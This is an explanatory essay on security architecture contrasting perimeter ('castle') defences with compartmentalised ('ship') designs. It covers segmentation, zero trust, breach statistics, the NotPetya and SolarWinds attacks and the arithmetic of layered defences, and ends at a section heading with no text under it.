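# Defence in depth and the trusted base: the "ships, not castles" argument in security architecture

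## What "ships, not castles" means

Security architecture is the part of computer security concerned with how a whole system fits together, rather than with repairing single faults. According to the lecture notes in MIT's *Security architecture*, its aims include defending against large classes of attack, preventing attacks that nobody knows about yet, and containing the damage when an attack succeeds. Engineers have long compared keeping attackers out to defending a castle with walls, a moat and a guarded gate. For containing damage, some prefer the comparison to a ship, whose builders assume that the hull will someday be breached and divide the inside into compartments to limit the flooding. "Ships, not castles" is the claim that people who build computer systems should likewise assume that some attacks will succeed and divide their systems to limit the damage.

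### The vocabulary

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is an input or program that takes advantage of such a flaw. Suppose a clerk at a small firm opens a document containing an exploit for a vulnerability in the program that displays it. The attacker's code now runs on her machine with her *privileges*, which are the things the machine allows her to do, such as read certain files or send mail in her name.

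What happens next depends on how the firm has arranged the systems around her machine. Many firms rely on a *perimeter*, a boundary around the whole system, and trust machines and users inside it by default. The file server and the payroll database then accept requests from her machine because it is inside the perimeter, and the attacker can spread from one to the next, which is called *lateral movement*. His *reach* (known in the trade as "blast radius") is everything he can read, change or stop from the part of the system he already controls. Vachon objects to this arrangement in *The Security Jawbreaker*: "Access to a system should not imply authority to use it."

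*Least privilege* is the rule that each part gets only the access its task needs. If the clerk never runs payroll, her account cannot open the payroll database, and neither can code that has hijacked her document viewer. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* traces the rule to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. A related term, *attack surface*, means the places where an attacker can supply input to a system or interact with it, such as the clerk's inbox.

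The clerk's document depends on a stack of hardware and software. The processor chip is at the bottom. Firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, runs on the chip. The operating system is the next level up, and it shares out memory and files among programs and enforces permissions. Applications such as the document viewer run on top of the operating system. Some also run an AI model, a very large file of numbers that turns input, usually text, into output. Each level relies on the ones below it. An ordinary application cannot keep a secret from an operating system that an attacker controls, and much the same is true of the operating system and the chip. According to MIT's notes on Google's servers, Google has to trust each server's hardware and BIOS (its firmware), so a vendor that ships a machine with a corrupt BIOS gives an attacker access below the operating system.

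In computer security, a part is *trusted* if the safety of the system relies on it, whether or not anyone has shown it to be reliable. This can mislead newcomers, because in ordinary speech people trust what has earned it. Teaching slides from NICTA (2014), an Australian research centre, define trusted entities as those "whose misbehaviour can cause insecurity", and list hardware, the operating system and the system administrator. The *trusted base* is all the trusted hardware, firmware and software. Its full name is trusted computing base, which the Orange Book, a US Defense Department standard, made a formal term. A part is *trustworthy* if evidence shows it is unlikely to misbehave. An operating system full of bugs is still trusted, so those bugs can make the system insecure. NICTA advises keeping the trusted base as small as possible, because somebody has to show that it is trustworthy.

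### Castles, and three meanings of "defence in depth"

*Guarding the Castle Keep* (Frincke and Bishop, 2004) calls the fortress "the original and most commonly used metaphor" in the field. Frincke and Bishop thought the metaphor useful but imprecise, and wanted to teach students where a real system differs from a fortress. The metaphor has lasted. *Beyond the Moat*, from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, still describes an attacker crossing a moat, dodging archers, getting through the gate and then hunting for the keys to the inner doors.

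ISACA uses that picture to explain *defence in depth*, which means having several protections so that the failure of one does not by itself cause a loss. Writers apply the term to at least three different arrangements, and much of the disagreement over castles comes from confusing them.

One picture of defence in depth is a set of concentric walls, all of which an attacker must get through to reach the valuables in the middle. The original military idea was subtler. *Adopting Immunological Metaphors in Cybersecurity Applications* (Duncan, 2022), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, quotes the security author Eric Byres, who describes defence in depth as slowing an advance and giving up ground to gain time. A wall that delays an attacker is therefore useful only if someone uses the time it gains.

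The term can also mean several independent controls on a single path. A bank might require a password, a code from a separate device and a colleague's approval before a large transfer goes through. These controls are not nested, and a thief who beats one is no closer to beating the others. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses the term in this sense for AI, to mean multiple redundant layers that each reduce the chance of catastrophe. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* adds that the layers should ideally be independent, so that the failure of one does not bring down the rest. Simon Woodside, whom Duncan also quotes, claims under the heading of the medieval castle that many independent layers make a breach geometrically harder. But the castle picture tends to hide the need for independence, because rings that look separate on a drawing can all be opened with one stolen administrator's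 password.

The remaining use is a sequence in time, in which different protections prevent, detect, contain and recover from an attack. A mail filter tries to block the malicious document. If it fails, monitoring detects the clerk's account copying files at three in the morning, narrow permissions limit what the account can access, and backups restore what the attacker destroyed.

Critics of the castle model mostly attack its concentric walls. In their 2016 book chapter *Computing in Compromised Environments*, Skillicorn, Leuprecht and Tait equate defence in depth with "higher, better layers of walls" and call the approach outmoded. They give three reasons. First, organisations cut openings in their own walls because they benefit from openness. Second, attackers gain from cheap computation while the walls grow more complex and so contain more vulnerabilities. Third, new habits of using technology,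 with the Millennial generation as their chief example, are dissolving the difference between inside and outside. They recommend getting used to working in environments that an attacker may already have compromised, and repeat this in a companion article, *Beyond the Castle Model of Cyber-risk and Cyber-security* (Leuprecht, Skillicorn and Tait, 2016). The argument about complexity applies to any kind of layer, since each new control is also new code. The other two arguments hardly apply to detection or recovery, and it is difficult to see how anyone could work in a compromised environment without both.

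*Walls Don't Work in Cyberspace* (Schneier, 2003) follows the same pattern. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, replaced the fortress with a town, where the door that admits customers also admits shoplifters. Instead of thicker walls, he wanted prevention combined with detection and response, which is most of the sequence that other people call defence in depth. He also claimed that detection and response are far more effective, and more cost-effective, than further prevention. He supported this with everyday comparisons (no bank does without an alarm because its vault is strong) and one case, in which his own company, Counterpane, caught an airline employee trying to break into a personnel server. The case shows that monitoring can catch an insider whom a perimeter would have let through, but not whether spending on detection and response improves security more than the same spending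 on prevention.

Real castles were also more sophisticated than the metaphor suggests. *Castles and Security* (Spitzner, 2000), a post to a mailing list for firewall specialists, describes Malbork, a fortress of the Teutonic Knights. Its designers expected to lose walls, so they built the inner ones higher than the outer to give defenders who fell back an advantage. Spitzner's example of a bad model was the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940, because it was a single static layer with little behind it. He noted that Malbork eventually fell too. In the same discussion, Grubin (2001) replied that no castle helps if someone inside drops the drawbridge, and that defenders should protect their most valuable assets rather than the network at large. Duncan's thesis also compares at length the 2009 sabotage of Iran's centrifuges at Natanz with the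 fall of the medieval Château Gaillard. Both sites were strong against frontal assault but weak against covert entry.

Another objection to walls comes from Jack Anderson, an analyst at the US Department of Homeland Security. *Bronze age defenses, modern attacks* (Braverman, 2018) quotes him as writing that "Walls don't fail gracefully." He borrowed the term "fence paradox" to describe how a trusted barrier encourages an organisation to gather more behind it, so that a breach does more damage. This is probably the best argument against perimeters. It applies even to a good wall, and it concerns how much a single breach can reach, which shipbuilders try to limit.

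The outer wall is still useful. Help Net Security's *Living in an Assume Breach world* advises defenders to accept that an attack will succeed, but it also recommends enough security everywhere to repel opportunistic attackers.

### Ships, and the Titanic

The phrase "ships, not castles" has no established author, but the idea appears in several places. *Design Information Security With Failure in Mind*, by the security practitioner Lenny Zeltser, starts from a US Coast Guard certificate recording that a passenger boat stays afloat with one of its compartments flooded. Zeltser concludes that security teams should detect trouble early and design systems so that a breach stays small. One way he suggests to keep a breach small is to divide a network into tiers by risk, using several firewalls, which filter network traffic. Firewalls are also the favoured tool of the castle approach, so the ship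 comparison does not reject walls. A ship's bulkheads, the steel partitions between its compartments, are walls too, but they are placed inside the ship on the assumption that the outer wall will fail.

The closest thing to the slogan in print is in *Sieges, Containerships, and Ecosystems* (2021) by Hilger, a US Navy engineering officer. He moves from besieged cities to shipping and recommends thinking in terms of containerships, not car carriers. His example is the MV Tricolor, a car carrier that sank in less than an hour and a half after a collision in 2002, as water rushed through its open decks. The containership that hit it, the Kariba, suffered only superficial damage. This is thin evidence, because superficial damage doesn't test a ship's compartments. Hilger also lists "expansive defense in depth" among his remedies, so he too rejects the walled-city model but keeps the term.

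Other writers on the theme have something to sell. SiliconANGLE's *Illumio co-founder talks security tactics* (2022) quotes PJ Kirner, whose company sells software for dividing networks, on the watertight compartments of submarines. *Unsinkable* (2017), a blog post by the software company Citrix, praises the Great Eastern, a Victorian liner that struck a rock in 1862 and survived a gash that Citrix says was more than 25 metres long and almost 3 metres wide. Citrix credits the ship's sixteen watertight compartments and double hull. But if the inner hull held, a second wall saved the ship and the compartments contributed little.

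Security writers have used other metaphors besides the ship. Schneier used a town, and OODA Loop's *IT security needs a new metaphor* reports a proposal for an airport, which anyone may enter but where checks control access to each area. Sandia National Laboratories' *Metaphors for cyber security* (2008) collected others from biology, health care and markets. *When Good Metaphors Go Bad*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such metaphors often become catchphrases that different people use to mean different things, and "defence in depth" is a fair example.

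The Titanic shows the limit of the ship analogy. Its hull had watertight compartments, so people believed it could not sink. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* uses the ship to illustrate compartmentalisation but calls it "actually a counterexample". Riverside Research's *Don't Let Your Systems Sink* (2025) explains that the bulkheads between compartments did not reach all the way up, so water could spill over the top of one into the next compartment. As the forward compartments filled, the bow sank lower and brought the top of the next bulkhead closer to the water, so each flooded compartment helped to flood its neighbour.

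Computers have the same fault, usually in the layer underneath. Two programs may be unable to read each other's files but still run on one operating system, so an attacker who takes over the operating system has both. Ships also face an easier problem, because an attacker looks for the weakest partition and learns from getting past it, while water does neither. If a firm has built all its partitions from the same product, one exploit may open them all. The Coast Guard's certificate covers a single flooded compartment on a boat with a known load. Few computer systems come with a statement that precise, and an intelligent attacker would deliberately try to breach a second compartment.

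### The argument, step by step

Without the imagery, the case for ships runs like this:

1. Attackers will get into some part of the system.
2. How much the owner then loses depends on the reach of that part.
3. So the owner should put effort into limiting reach and into recovering, and not only into keeping attackers out.

The first step is to *assume breach*, which means designing a system on the assumption that an attacker already controls some part of it or will do so. O'Reilly's *Assume breach* quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency, in 2012: "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in." This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but a simple calculation supports the premise for large systems. Suppose each of a thousand machines independently has a 1 in 200 chance of being compromised in a given year (an invented figure). The chance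 that none is compromised is 0.995 to the power 1,000, which is under 1 per cent. The premise is far weaker for one isolated machine with a single job. Breaches can also have mundane causes. *Defenders have to be right 100% of the time* (2019), published by APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, lists a tool that the firm bought but never installed, an alert lost among thousands of false ones, and a user who clicks on a bad link.

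Hilger's account of the NotPetya malware of 2017 illustrates the second step. The malware entered the shipping group Maersk through software from one Ukrainian company and cost the group an estimated 250 to 300 million dollars. Hilger writes that a single offline service in Ghana saved Maersk. That service was out of the malware's reach by luck rather than by design. Grubin's remark about crown jewels implies an exception to the premise. If the first part to be compromised already holds the one thing worth stealing, limiting the attacker's reach from there saves little.

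These premises support the conclusion only if the separation between compartments holds, a condition that advocates of ships seldom state. A *compartment* is a part of a system that can affect other parts only through defined and checked channels. Something has to enforce that restriction while an attacker inside one compartment probes for a way around it. If the enforcement fails, the attacker can reach the rest of the system despite the partitions.

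The missing premise is also in tension with the first one. If attackers can get into any part, they can get into the part that does the separating. The argument therefore works only if the separators are harder to break than the things they separate. There is some reason to hope for this, since a separator can be small and do very little. In *Defence in Depth*, a set of university lecture slides, Ročkai (2018) says the plan of writing bulletproof code "never works in practice", and then points to seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers have proved mathematically that its code meets its specification.

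But compartments have to cooperate. The clerk's viewer must receive documents from somewhere, and the payroll program must be able to pay people. *Uphold Voluntarism*, a text on digital defence, argues that much insecurity arises because programmers start with sound boundaries, then poke holes in them so that the pieces can work together, creating vulnerabilities that no one understands until too late. Each hole needs a check, and if a faulty check would let an attacker through, the code that performs it belongs to the trusted base. Adding compartments can therefore reduce what an attacker can reach from any one of them while increasing the amount of code the owner has to trust outright.

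## Network boundaries: one outer wall or many inner ones

A single firewall between a firm's network and the internet forms a perimeter. The firm can also build compartments inside that perimeter by dividing the network into *segments*, which are groups of machines with a filter between each group and the rest.

### How a perimeter works, and how attackers get in

Data travels in small packets, and a firewall checks each one against a list of rules about its source, its destination and the service it is for. A typical list lets staff open connections to the outside, lets the replies back in, and drops connections that outsiders try to start. The firm then adds exceptions, such as one for its public website. If no exception covers the file server, a stranger on the internet cannot send it anything, even if the server has many flaws.

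Staff who work from home need an exception too, so the firm installs a remote-access gateway, usually a VPN (virtual private network) appliance. The gateway accepts connections from anywhere, checks a username and password, and carries the user's traffic into the internal network through an encrypted tunnel. Once connected, a home laptop has much the same access as an office machine.

Inside the network, most firms run a directory server, which stores everyone's accounts and lists who may administer what. On Windows networks this is usually Microsoft's Active Directory. Administrators use it to install software or change settings on thousands of machines at once. According to MIT's notes, the weakness of the whole arrangement is that it has no second line of defence once someone has penetrated it.

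A stolen password is the simplest way into a network, and criminals sell them. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* reports prices of about 700 dollars for access to an ordinary account and 1,300 for an administrator's. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report from Google's incident-response firm, describes how one ransomware group attacks without needing a software flaw. The group logs in to the VPN with a stolen or guessed password and scans the network. It then runs a tool that extracts passwords from the machines it reaches, and uses those passwords to get into more machines. Finally, it steals data, encrypts what it can and demands payment.

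A second login factor, such as a physical key, makes a stolen password much less useful, but only where the firm requires it. *State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026) found that 97 per cent of victims whose attackers got in with compromised credentials had a second factor enabled somewhere. The gaps were in places such as VPNs and the consoles that control firewalls. Sophos sells security services and drew partly on its own cases, but the finding is plausible because old gateways are awkward to upgrade.

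The gateway itself can also have flaws. It has to process data from users before authenticating them, so its login code is part of the firm's attack surface, and an attacker who exploits that code controls a machine connected to both sides of the wall. Mandiant followed an espionage group, which it links to China, that exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same VPN product within three months. The group took legitimate passwords from the appliance's configuration files, used them to log in to the VPN, and moved on to the systems that manage backups and servers. In one case it copied a backup of the system that stored administrators' passwords and extracted the passwords from the copy elsewhere.

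Such appliances often can't run the monitoring software that firms put on laptops and servers, so intruders can stay on them for a long time. Patching also comes late. Mandiant estimates that attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after the release of a fix in 2018, but 7 days before it in 2025. According to SecurityWeek's coverage of the previous year's Verizon report, gateways and similar devices were 22 per cent of the targets in breaches that began with an exploited flaw, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. Owners had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of those flaws.

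### Entry routes and speed

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, contributed by almost a hundred organisations. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 per cent of them and by abusing credentials in 13 per cent. Mandiant's figures for its own investigations in 2025 are close for exploits and differ on the rest:

| First way in | Share of all cases | Share of ransomware cases |
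|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 32% | 27% |
| Voice phishing (a caller tricks staff) | 11% | – |
| Access gained earlier by another group | 10% | 30% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 10% |
| Password guessing | – | 20% |

(A dash means that the report gives no separate figure.) Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) ranks the routes in the opposite order, with valid accounts without a second factor at 43.9 per cent of incidents and exploits at 24.6 per cent. Each firm sees its own clients and sorts cases into its own categories, so I wouldn't base a budget on the exact order.

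"Exploited flaw" also covers far more than gateways. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, running on servers that their owners had deliberately exposed to the internet. Firewalls are configured to let traffic through to such servers. Many known flaws also remain unfixed. Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, and took a median of 43 days to do so.

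Attackers' speed inside the network is harder to measure. Mandiant says that ransomware groups frequently seize administrative control within hours of getting in, which is less precise than a median. In one of its cases, an employee's browser picked up malware from a compromised website. About 70 minutes later the malware installed a second criminal group's tool, and about 45 minutes after that the second group connected and began exploring. It later stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and encrypted the servers.

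Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) also reports a median of 22 seconds between one group's break-in and a second group's gaining access to the same victim. This does not measure how quickly an attacker spreads, since both groups may have accessed only one machine. It still matters to defenders, because it leaves them almost no time in which they can treat the first infection as minor.

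### NotPetya and SolarWinds

Two attacks did more than any others to discredit the trusted interior. Both came in through software that the victims had chosen to install.

NotPetya began on 27 June 2017 with an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine. According to the analysis Microsoft published that day, the malware then spread by exploiting flaws in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed in March. It also stole passwords from each infected machine and used them, through ordinary administration tools, to run itself on others. Patching most machines was not enough, because one unpatched machine on which an administrator had logged in could give the malware the password to hundreds of patched ones. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that had encountered the malware, and found infections in 64 other countries.

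Hilger put the shipping group Maersk's loss from NotPetya at up to 300 million dollars. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired* (2018), Maersk had about 150 directory servers, which copied their data to one another so that any of them could replace another. This protected the data against a broken disk, but NotPetya wiped every copy it could reach, and the only one that survived was on a machine in Ghana that was offline.

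The total cost is uncertain. Greenberg reports a White House estimate of more than 10 billion dollars, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to him. When the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, it put the losses of just three victims at nearly 1 billion dollars.

The SolarWinds attack was quieter. Attackers inserted malicious code into Orion, the company's program for monitoring and managing networks, while SolarWinds was building an update, so the update carried the company's genuine digital signature. In a December 2020 filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SolarWinds said it was notifying about 33,000 customers and believed fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. The attackers pursued only a small fraction of those customers. In February 2021 the White House said the victims were nine federal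 agencies and about 100 companies.

Orion was a good place to start because it needed wide access to do its job. FireEye, the security firm that found the malware, reported that it lay dormant for up to two weeks and then disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that in some cases the attackers had also forged the signed tokens that a login server issues to prove a user's identity to other systems, so they could impersonate any user. There is no agreed total for the damage. SolarWinds paid 26 million dollars to settle with its shareholders, but there is no reliable way to price stolen government email.

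In both cases the outer wall worked as designed and let in an update from a supplier. TechTarget, summarising Verizon's categories, distinguishes this from two other kinds of breach involving outside firms. Attackers can break into a supplier that holds the victim's data, as with the Snowflake attack, or enter the victim's network through a supplier's connection, as at the retailer Target. A perimeter does little against any of the three. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48 per cent of breaches in its latest data.

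### What inner walls are worth

Suppose a firm has 1,000 machines of equal value, and attackers have a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking into each one directly in a given year. Suppose also that these break-ins are independent, that an attacker who breaks into one machine always gains control of every other machine reachable from it, and that nobody detects the attack in time to stop it. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare designs.

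On a *flat* network, where every machine can reach every other, one break-in compromises every machine. If a firm has 1,000 machines, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being broken into in a year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63.2 per cent. The expected loss is therefore about 632 machines a year.

If the firm divides the network into 20 segments of 50 machines, with perfect seals between them, the chance that attackers break into a given segment is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.88 per cent. Each break-in compromises 50 machines, so the expected loss is 20 × 0.0488 × 50, or about 49 machines. The firm is still exactly as likely to suffer a breach during the year. Nearly all of the gain comes from losing 50 machines at a time instead of 1,000.

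The general formula is the chance of a breach times the value within reach, summed over the segments:

expected loss = q₁V₁ + q₂V₂ + … + qₖVₖ

Here qᵢ is the chance that attackers break into segment i, and Vᵢ is the value they can reach from it. The sum is correct only if attackers cannot reach the same value from two different segments. Treating each machine on the flat network as its own segment would give 1,000 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1,000 machines, which is too high because it counts the same loss twice in any year with two break-ins. The flat network has to count as a single segment.

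Real segments do overlap, usually because the same administrators manage all of them. If the firm has one administration server that controls every machine, and an attacker who takes a segment has a 20 per cent chance of also taking the server, then each segment has a 0.2 × 0.0488 = 0.976 per cent chance of giving an attacker the server. The chance that at least one of the 20 segments does so is about 17.8 per cent. Because the server controls every machine, this adds 178 machines to the expected loss. Segments that fall in years when the server survives add another 32, for a total of about 210.

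| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing everything | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 63% | 632 machines |
| 20 sealed segments of 50 | practically nil | 49 |
| 20 segments, 20% chance of losing the shared server | 18% | 210 |
| 20 segments, 5% chance of losing the shared server | 5% | 92 |
| 100 segments of 10, 20% chance of losing the shared server | 18% | 187 |

The last two rows are the useful ones for a firm deciding what to do next. Making the segments a fifth of the size reduces the expected loss from 210 to only 187, assuming that each fallen segment still has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the server. Protecting the server better, so that this chance falls to 5 per cent, reduces the expected loss to 92. An 18 per cent annual chance of losing everything also means a roughly 86 per cent chance of it happening at least once in a decade, and a business that could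 not survive that should give this risk more weight than the average loss.

The assumptions overstate the benefit of inner walls in some ways and understate it in others. The weakest assumption is that segments are breached independently, since a single flaw in a program installed everywhere can open many segments at once. The calculation also treats machines as equal, but a segment of 50 that holds all the customer records is worth far more than a segment of 50 printers. On the other hand, it leaves out the time it takes to cross a boundary and the detectable activity this creates, both of which give defenders a chance to intervene.

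The shared server is the realistic part of the example. Mandiant describes attackers who used the directory's management functions to start ransomware on thousands of machines. Others added one hijacked account to a directory group and so became administrators of every connected *hypervisor*, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical one. Mandiant advises firms to take hypervisors and backup systems out of the main directory altogether and manage them from a separate, firewalled segment, which would lower the 20 per cent in the example.

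Barriers between compartments can also fail in less dramatic ways. In one of Mandiant's cases, a firm had given an outside supplier a virtual desktop, with rules limiting which programs could run on it. Attackers logged in with stolen credentials, got around the rules and moved into the firm's own network, even though the desktop would have looked like a compartment on a diagram.

### Zero trust, followed through one request

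If smaller segments are better, the limit is a segment around each resource, with a check on each request to use it. This is the idea behind *zero trust*, in which a user or machine is not trusted just because of where it is on the network. The standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* by Rose, Borchert, Mitchell and colleagues (2020), which the US standards agency NIST published as Special Publication 800-207.

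The NIST design has two main parts. A *policy enforcement point* stands between the user and the resource and opens or closes the connection. A *policy decision point* decides whether to allow it. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

Suppose a payroll officer wants to open a salary file from home:

1. Her laptop sends the request to the enforcement point, which is the only route to the payroll application.
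2. The enforcement point passes the request to the decision point and keeps the connection closed in the meantime.
3. The policy engine gathers what the firm knows: who she is and how she logged in, whether the laptop is on the firm's inventory and has its patches, what the rules say about payroll, and whether anything in recent logs looks wrong.
4. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator issues credentials for this session and instructs the enforcement point to open a path to the payroll application.
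5. The enforcement point keeps watch over the session and closes it when it ends, or earlier if the policy engine withdraws its approval.

The policy engine would refuse the same request from the clerk's hijacked machine in the earlier example, even though that machine is inside the building. If the attacker had hijacked the payroll officer's laptop instead, he could wait until she logged in and use her session, and the account, device and request would all pass the engine's checks. Zero trust would limit him to what she can reach, which is an improvement over a flat network, but it wouldn't detect him unless he behaved unusually.

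Some trust still depends on location. NIST calls the area behind the enforcement point an implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport's departure area, where everyone has passed through the same checkpoint. The aim is to make this zone as small as possible. Placing a gateway in front of a single application leaves a much smaller zone than placing it in front of a whole data centre, which is much like the old perimeter.

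Google had tried this at scale before NIST wrote it down. After the 2009 intrusion known as Operation Aurora, the company started BeyondCorp, a project Ward and Beyer described in *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* (2014). Google moved its internal applications behind a proxy reachable from the internet, and put staff laptops in its offices on a network with almost no special privileges. Access depended on the user, the device and the application. A laptop needed a certificate proving it was Google's, and software used current information about each user and device to compute how far to trust them.

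The change took years. Before moving employees to the new network, Google's engineers analysed the traffic from people in different jobs and simulated the network on employees' machines to see what would stop working. *BeyondCorp: Design to Deployment at Google* (Osborn, McWilliams, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) reports that the device inventory combined data from more than fifteen sources, which sometimes held conflicting information about what a given machine was.

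BeyondCorp concerned employees, but Google applied similar thinking to its servers. According to MIT's notes, each service accepts requests only from services on an approved list. For example, Gmail is allowed to request data from the Contacts service, but other services are not. For some requests, the calling service also needs a short-lived ticket showing that it is acting for a particular user, so a hijacked Gmail server can't simply request everybody's contacts.

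These changes move trust to the policy engine, the login system and the device inventory, which now decide who reaches what and so belong to the trusted base. An attacker who controls the policy engine has the same master key that the administration server provided in the worked example. The threats listed in NIST's document include subversion of the decision process, stolen credentials, and attacks that lock everyone out by taking the decision point offline.

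Attackers already target these parts. In many of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, they exploited misconfigured certificate services to create or impersonate administrators, and the resulting accounts were exempt from the second login factor. Another group phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked staff to reset passwords and login factors. A policy engine that relied on the reset credentials would have approved the caller's requests. Some firms have had to disconnect their login systems to stop an attack from spreading, which also shut down their business.

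### How good is the evidence?

Surprisingly few people have measured whether segmentation or zero trust reduces losses from breaches. Google's BeyondCorp papers describe design and migration but don't give breach rates before and after. The incident reports from Verizon and Mandiant cover organisations that attackers broke into, so they show how intruders spread but not how often a good inner wall stopped them.

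IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2021* is one of the few sources that gives figures. It surveyed organisations that had suffered a breach, and those with a mature zero-trust programme reported an average cost of 3.28 million dollars, against 5.04 million for those with none. The gap is large, but the comparison can't show how much of it is due to the architecture, because firms with mature programmes probably also have more staff, better backups and more attentive managers. IBM also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

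A better-known result from Google concerns one ingredient, physical security keys. The company told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. The result supports the use of keys, but it doesn't show what happens after an attacker gets in some other way.

So the case for inner walls rests mostly on reasoning like the worked example and on detailed accounts of damaging attacks. I find it convincing for flat networks, where the mechanism is simple and NotPetya demonstrated it at enormous expense. It is a weaker argument for any particular product, or for moving from twenty segments to two thousand.

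### What the outer wall still does

The formula for expected loss has two factors, and a perimeter works on the chance of a breach. If an outer firewall cut each machine's yearly chance from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the expected loss on the flat network would fall from 632 machines to about 95. Twenty sealed segments without that firewall would do better, at 49, but a firm with both would expect to lose about 5. (The tenfold reduction is another invented figure, and layers do not always combine so neatly.)

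Many of the attacks a firewall stops are aimed at no one in particular. In the 2001 exchange in which Grubin defended the crown jewels, Robert Graham compared the constant automated probing of machines on the internet to background radiation. He also pointed out that defenders underestimate their risk when they picture one enemy choosing one target, because there are many attackers and any of them may stumble on any victim. A rule that drops unsolicited connections blocks most of these attackers with very little effort and leaves monitoring staff fewer alarms to read. Breach statistics don't include these blocked attempts, so they make perimeters look less effective than they are.

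The SolarWinds attack offers some evidence for boundaries, though for outgoing traffic. In a 2021 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the servers running Orion would have neutralised the malware, which needed to contact its operators for instructions. CISA had seen victims whose firewalls did this, and there a long-established control stopped a highly sophisticated attack from going further. It added that such a rule would not suit every agency or stop every kind of intrusion.

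Some machines have no protection other than a network boundary. Infosecurity Magazine's examples are a water utility's controller, certified in 2011, and a hospital's infusion pump whose maker has changed hands twice. There may be no supplier left to write a patch, and the owner may not have the source code. Such devices also can't be expected to run the software or hold the certificates that a zero-trust design requires of a laptop. The article argues for hardening the compiled program on the device, but a filter in front of the device is often easier to arrange, and it can allow the pump to exchange data with only one hospital server. Equipment like this is a good reason to run zero trust and perimeters side by side, as NIST expected most organisations to do for a long time.

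## Stacked layers: when protections multiply and when they fail together

A firm that runs both a perimeter and zero trust hopes any attack that gets past one layer will still face the other. How much adding layers helps depends on whether they fail independently, and on whether the threat is an accident or a person who can learn from each attempt.

### The product rule

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth. It then gives the formula behind the recommendation. If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability

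m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Suppose the clerk with the malicious document works at a firm that has a mail filter, a program on her machine that looks for suspicious behaviour, and a rule that blocks unknown programs from running. Each misses 10 per cent of attacks (all figures here are invented). Of 1,000 malicious documents, the filter lets through 100, the monitoring program misses 10 of those, and the blocking rule misses one of the 10. Together, the three mediocre layers miss 0.1 per cent, and a single layer that good would probably be much harder to build.

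The weak point is the assumption of independence. The monitoring program has to catch 90 per cent of the documents that the filter missed, which are not a random sample because they were all good enough to fool a filter.

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several protections at once for one shared reason, such as a stolen administrator's password that can switch all three off. Suppose a tenth of each layer's misses are of this kind. Then 1 per cent of attacks get past everything for the shared reason. Each layer's other misses, 9 per cent of all attacks, fall among the remaining 99 per cent, so each layer misses one in eleven of those. If these misses are independent, the total is

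0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ ≈ 0.0107

or about 1.1 per cent, more than ten times the earlier answer. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. It limits how much further layers can do:

| Layers | Attacks that get through if all misses are independent | If a tenth of each layer's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
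| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

With three layers in place, a fourth adds almost no protection, leaving the total at 1.01 per cent. Halving the misses that each of the three layers makes on its own has the same result. Halving the shared misses, without otherwise improving any layer, lowers the total to about 0.6 per cent. A firm in this position should find out what its existing layers have in common instead of adding more.

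Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to catch, and each of three layers misses 82 per cent of those attacks and 2 per cent of the rest. Each layer then misses 10 per cent of attacks overall. But about 55 per cent of the hard-to-catch attacks (0.82³) get past all three layers, so 5.5 per cent of all attacks get through, which testing each layer separately would not reveal.

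An accident in 1961 shows how a shared cause can disable layers that look separate. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective. Only a low-voltage switch was left, and it held. The accident is at least as good an argument for checking which layers one event can disable as it is for having many layers, the lesson usually drawn from it.

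### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

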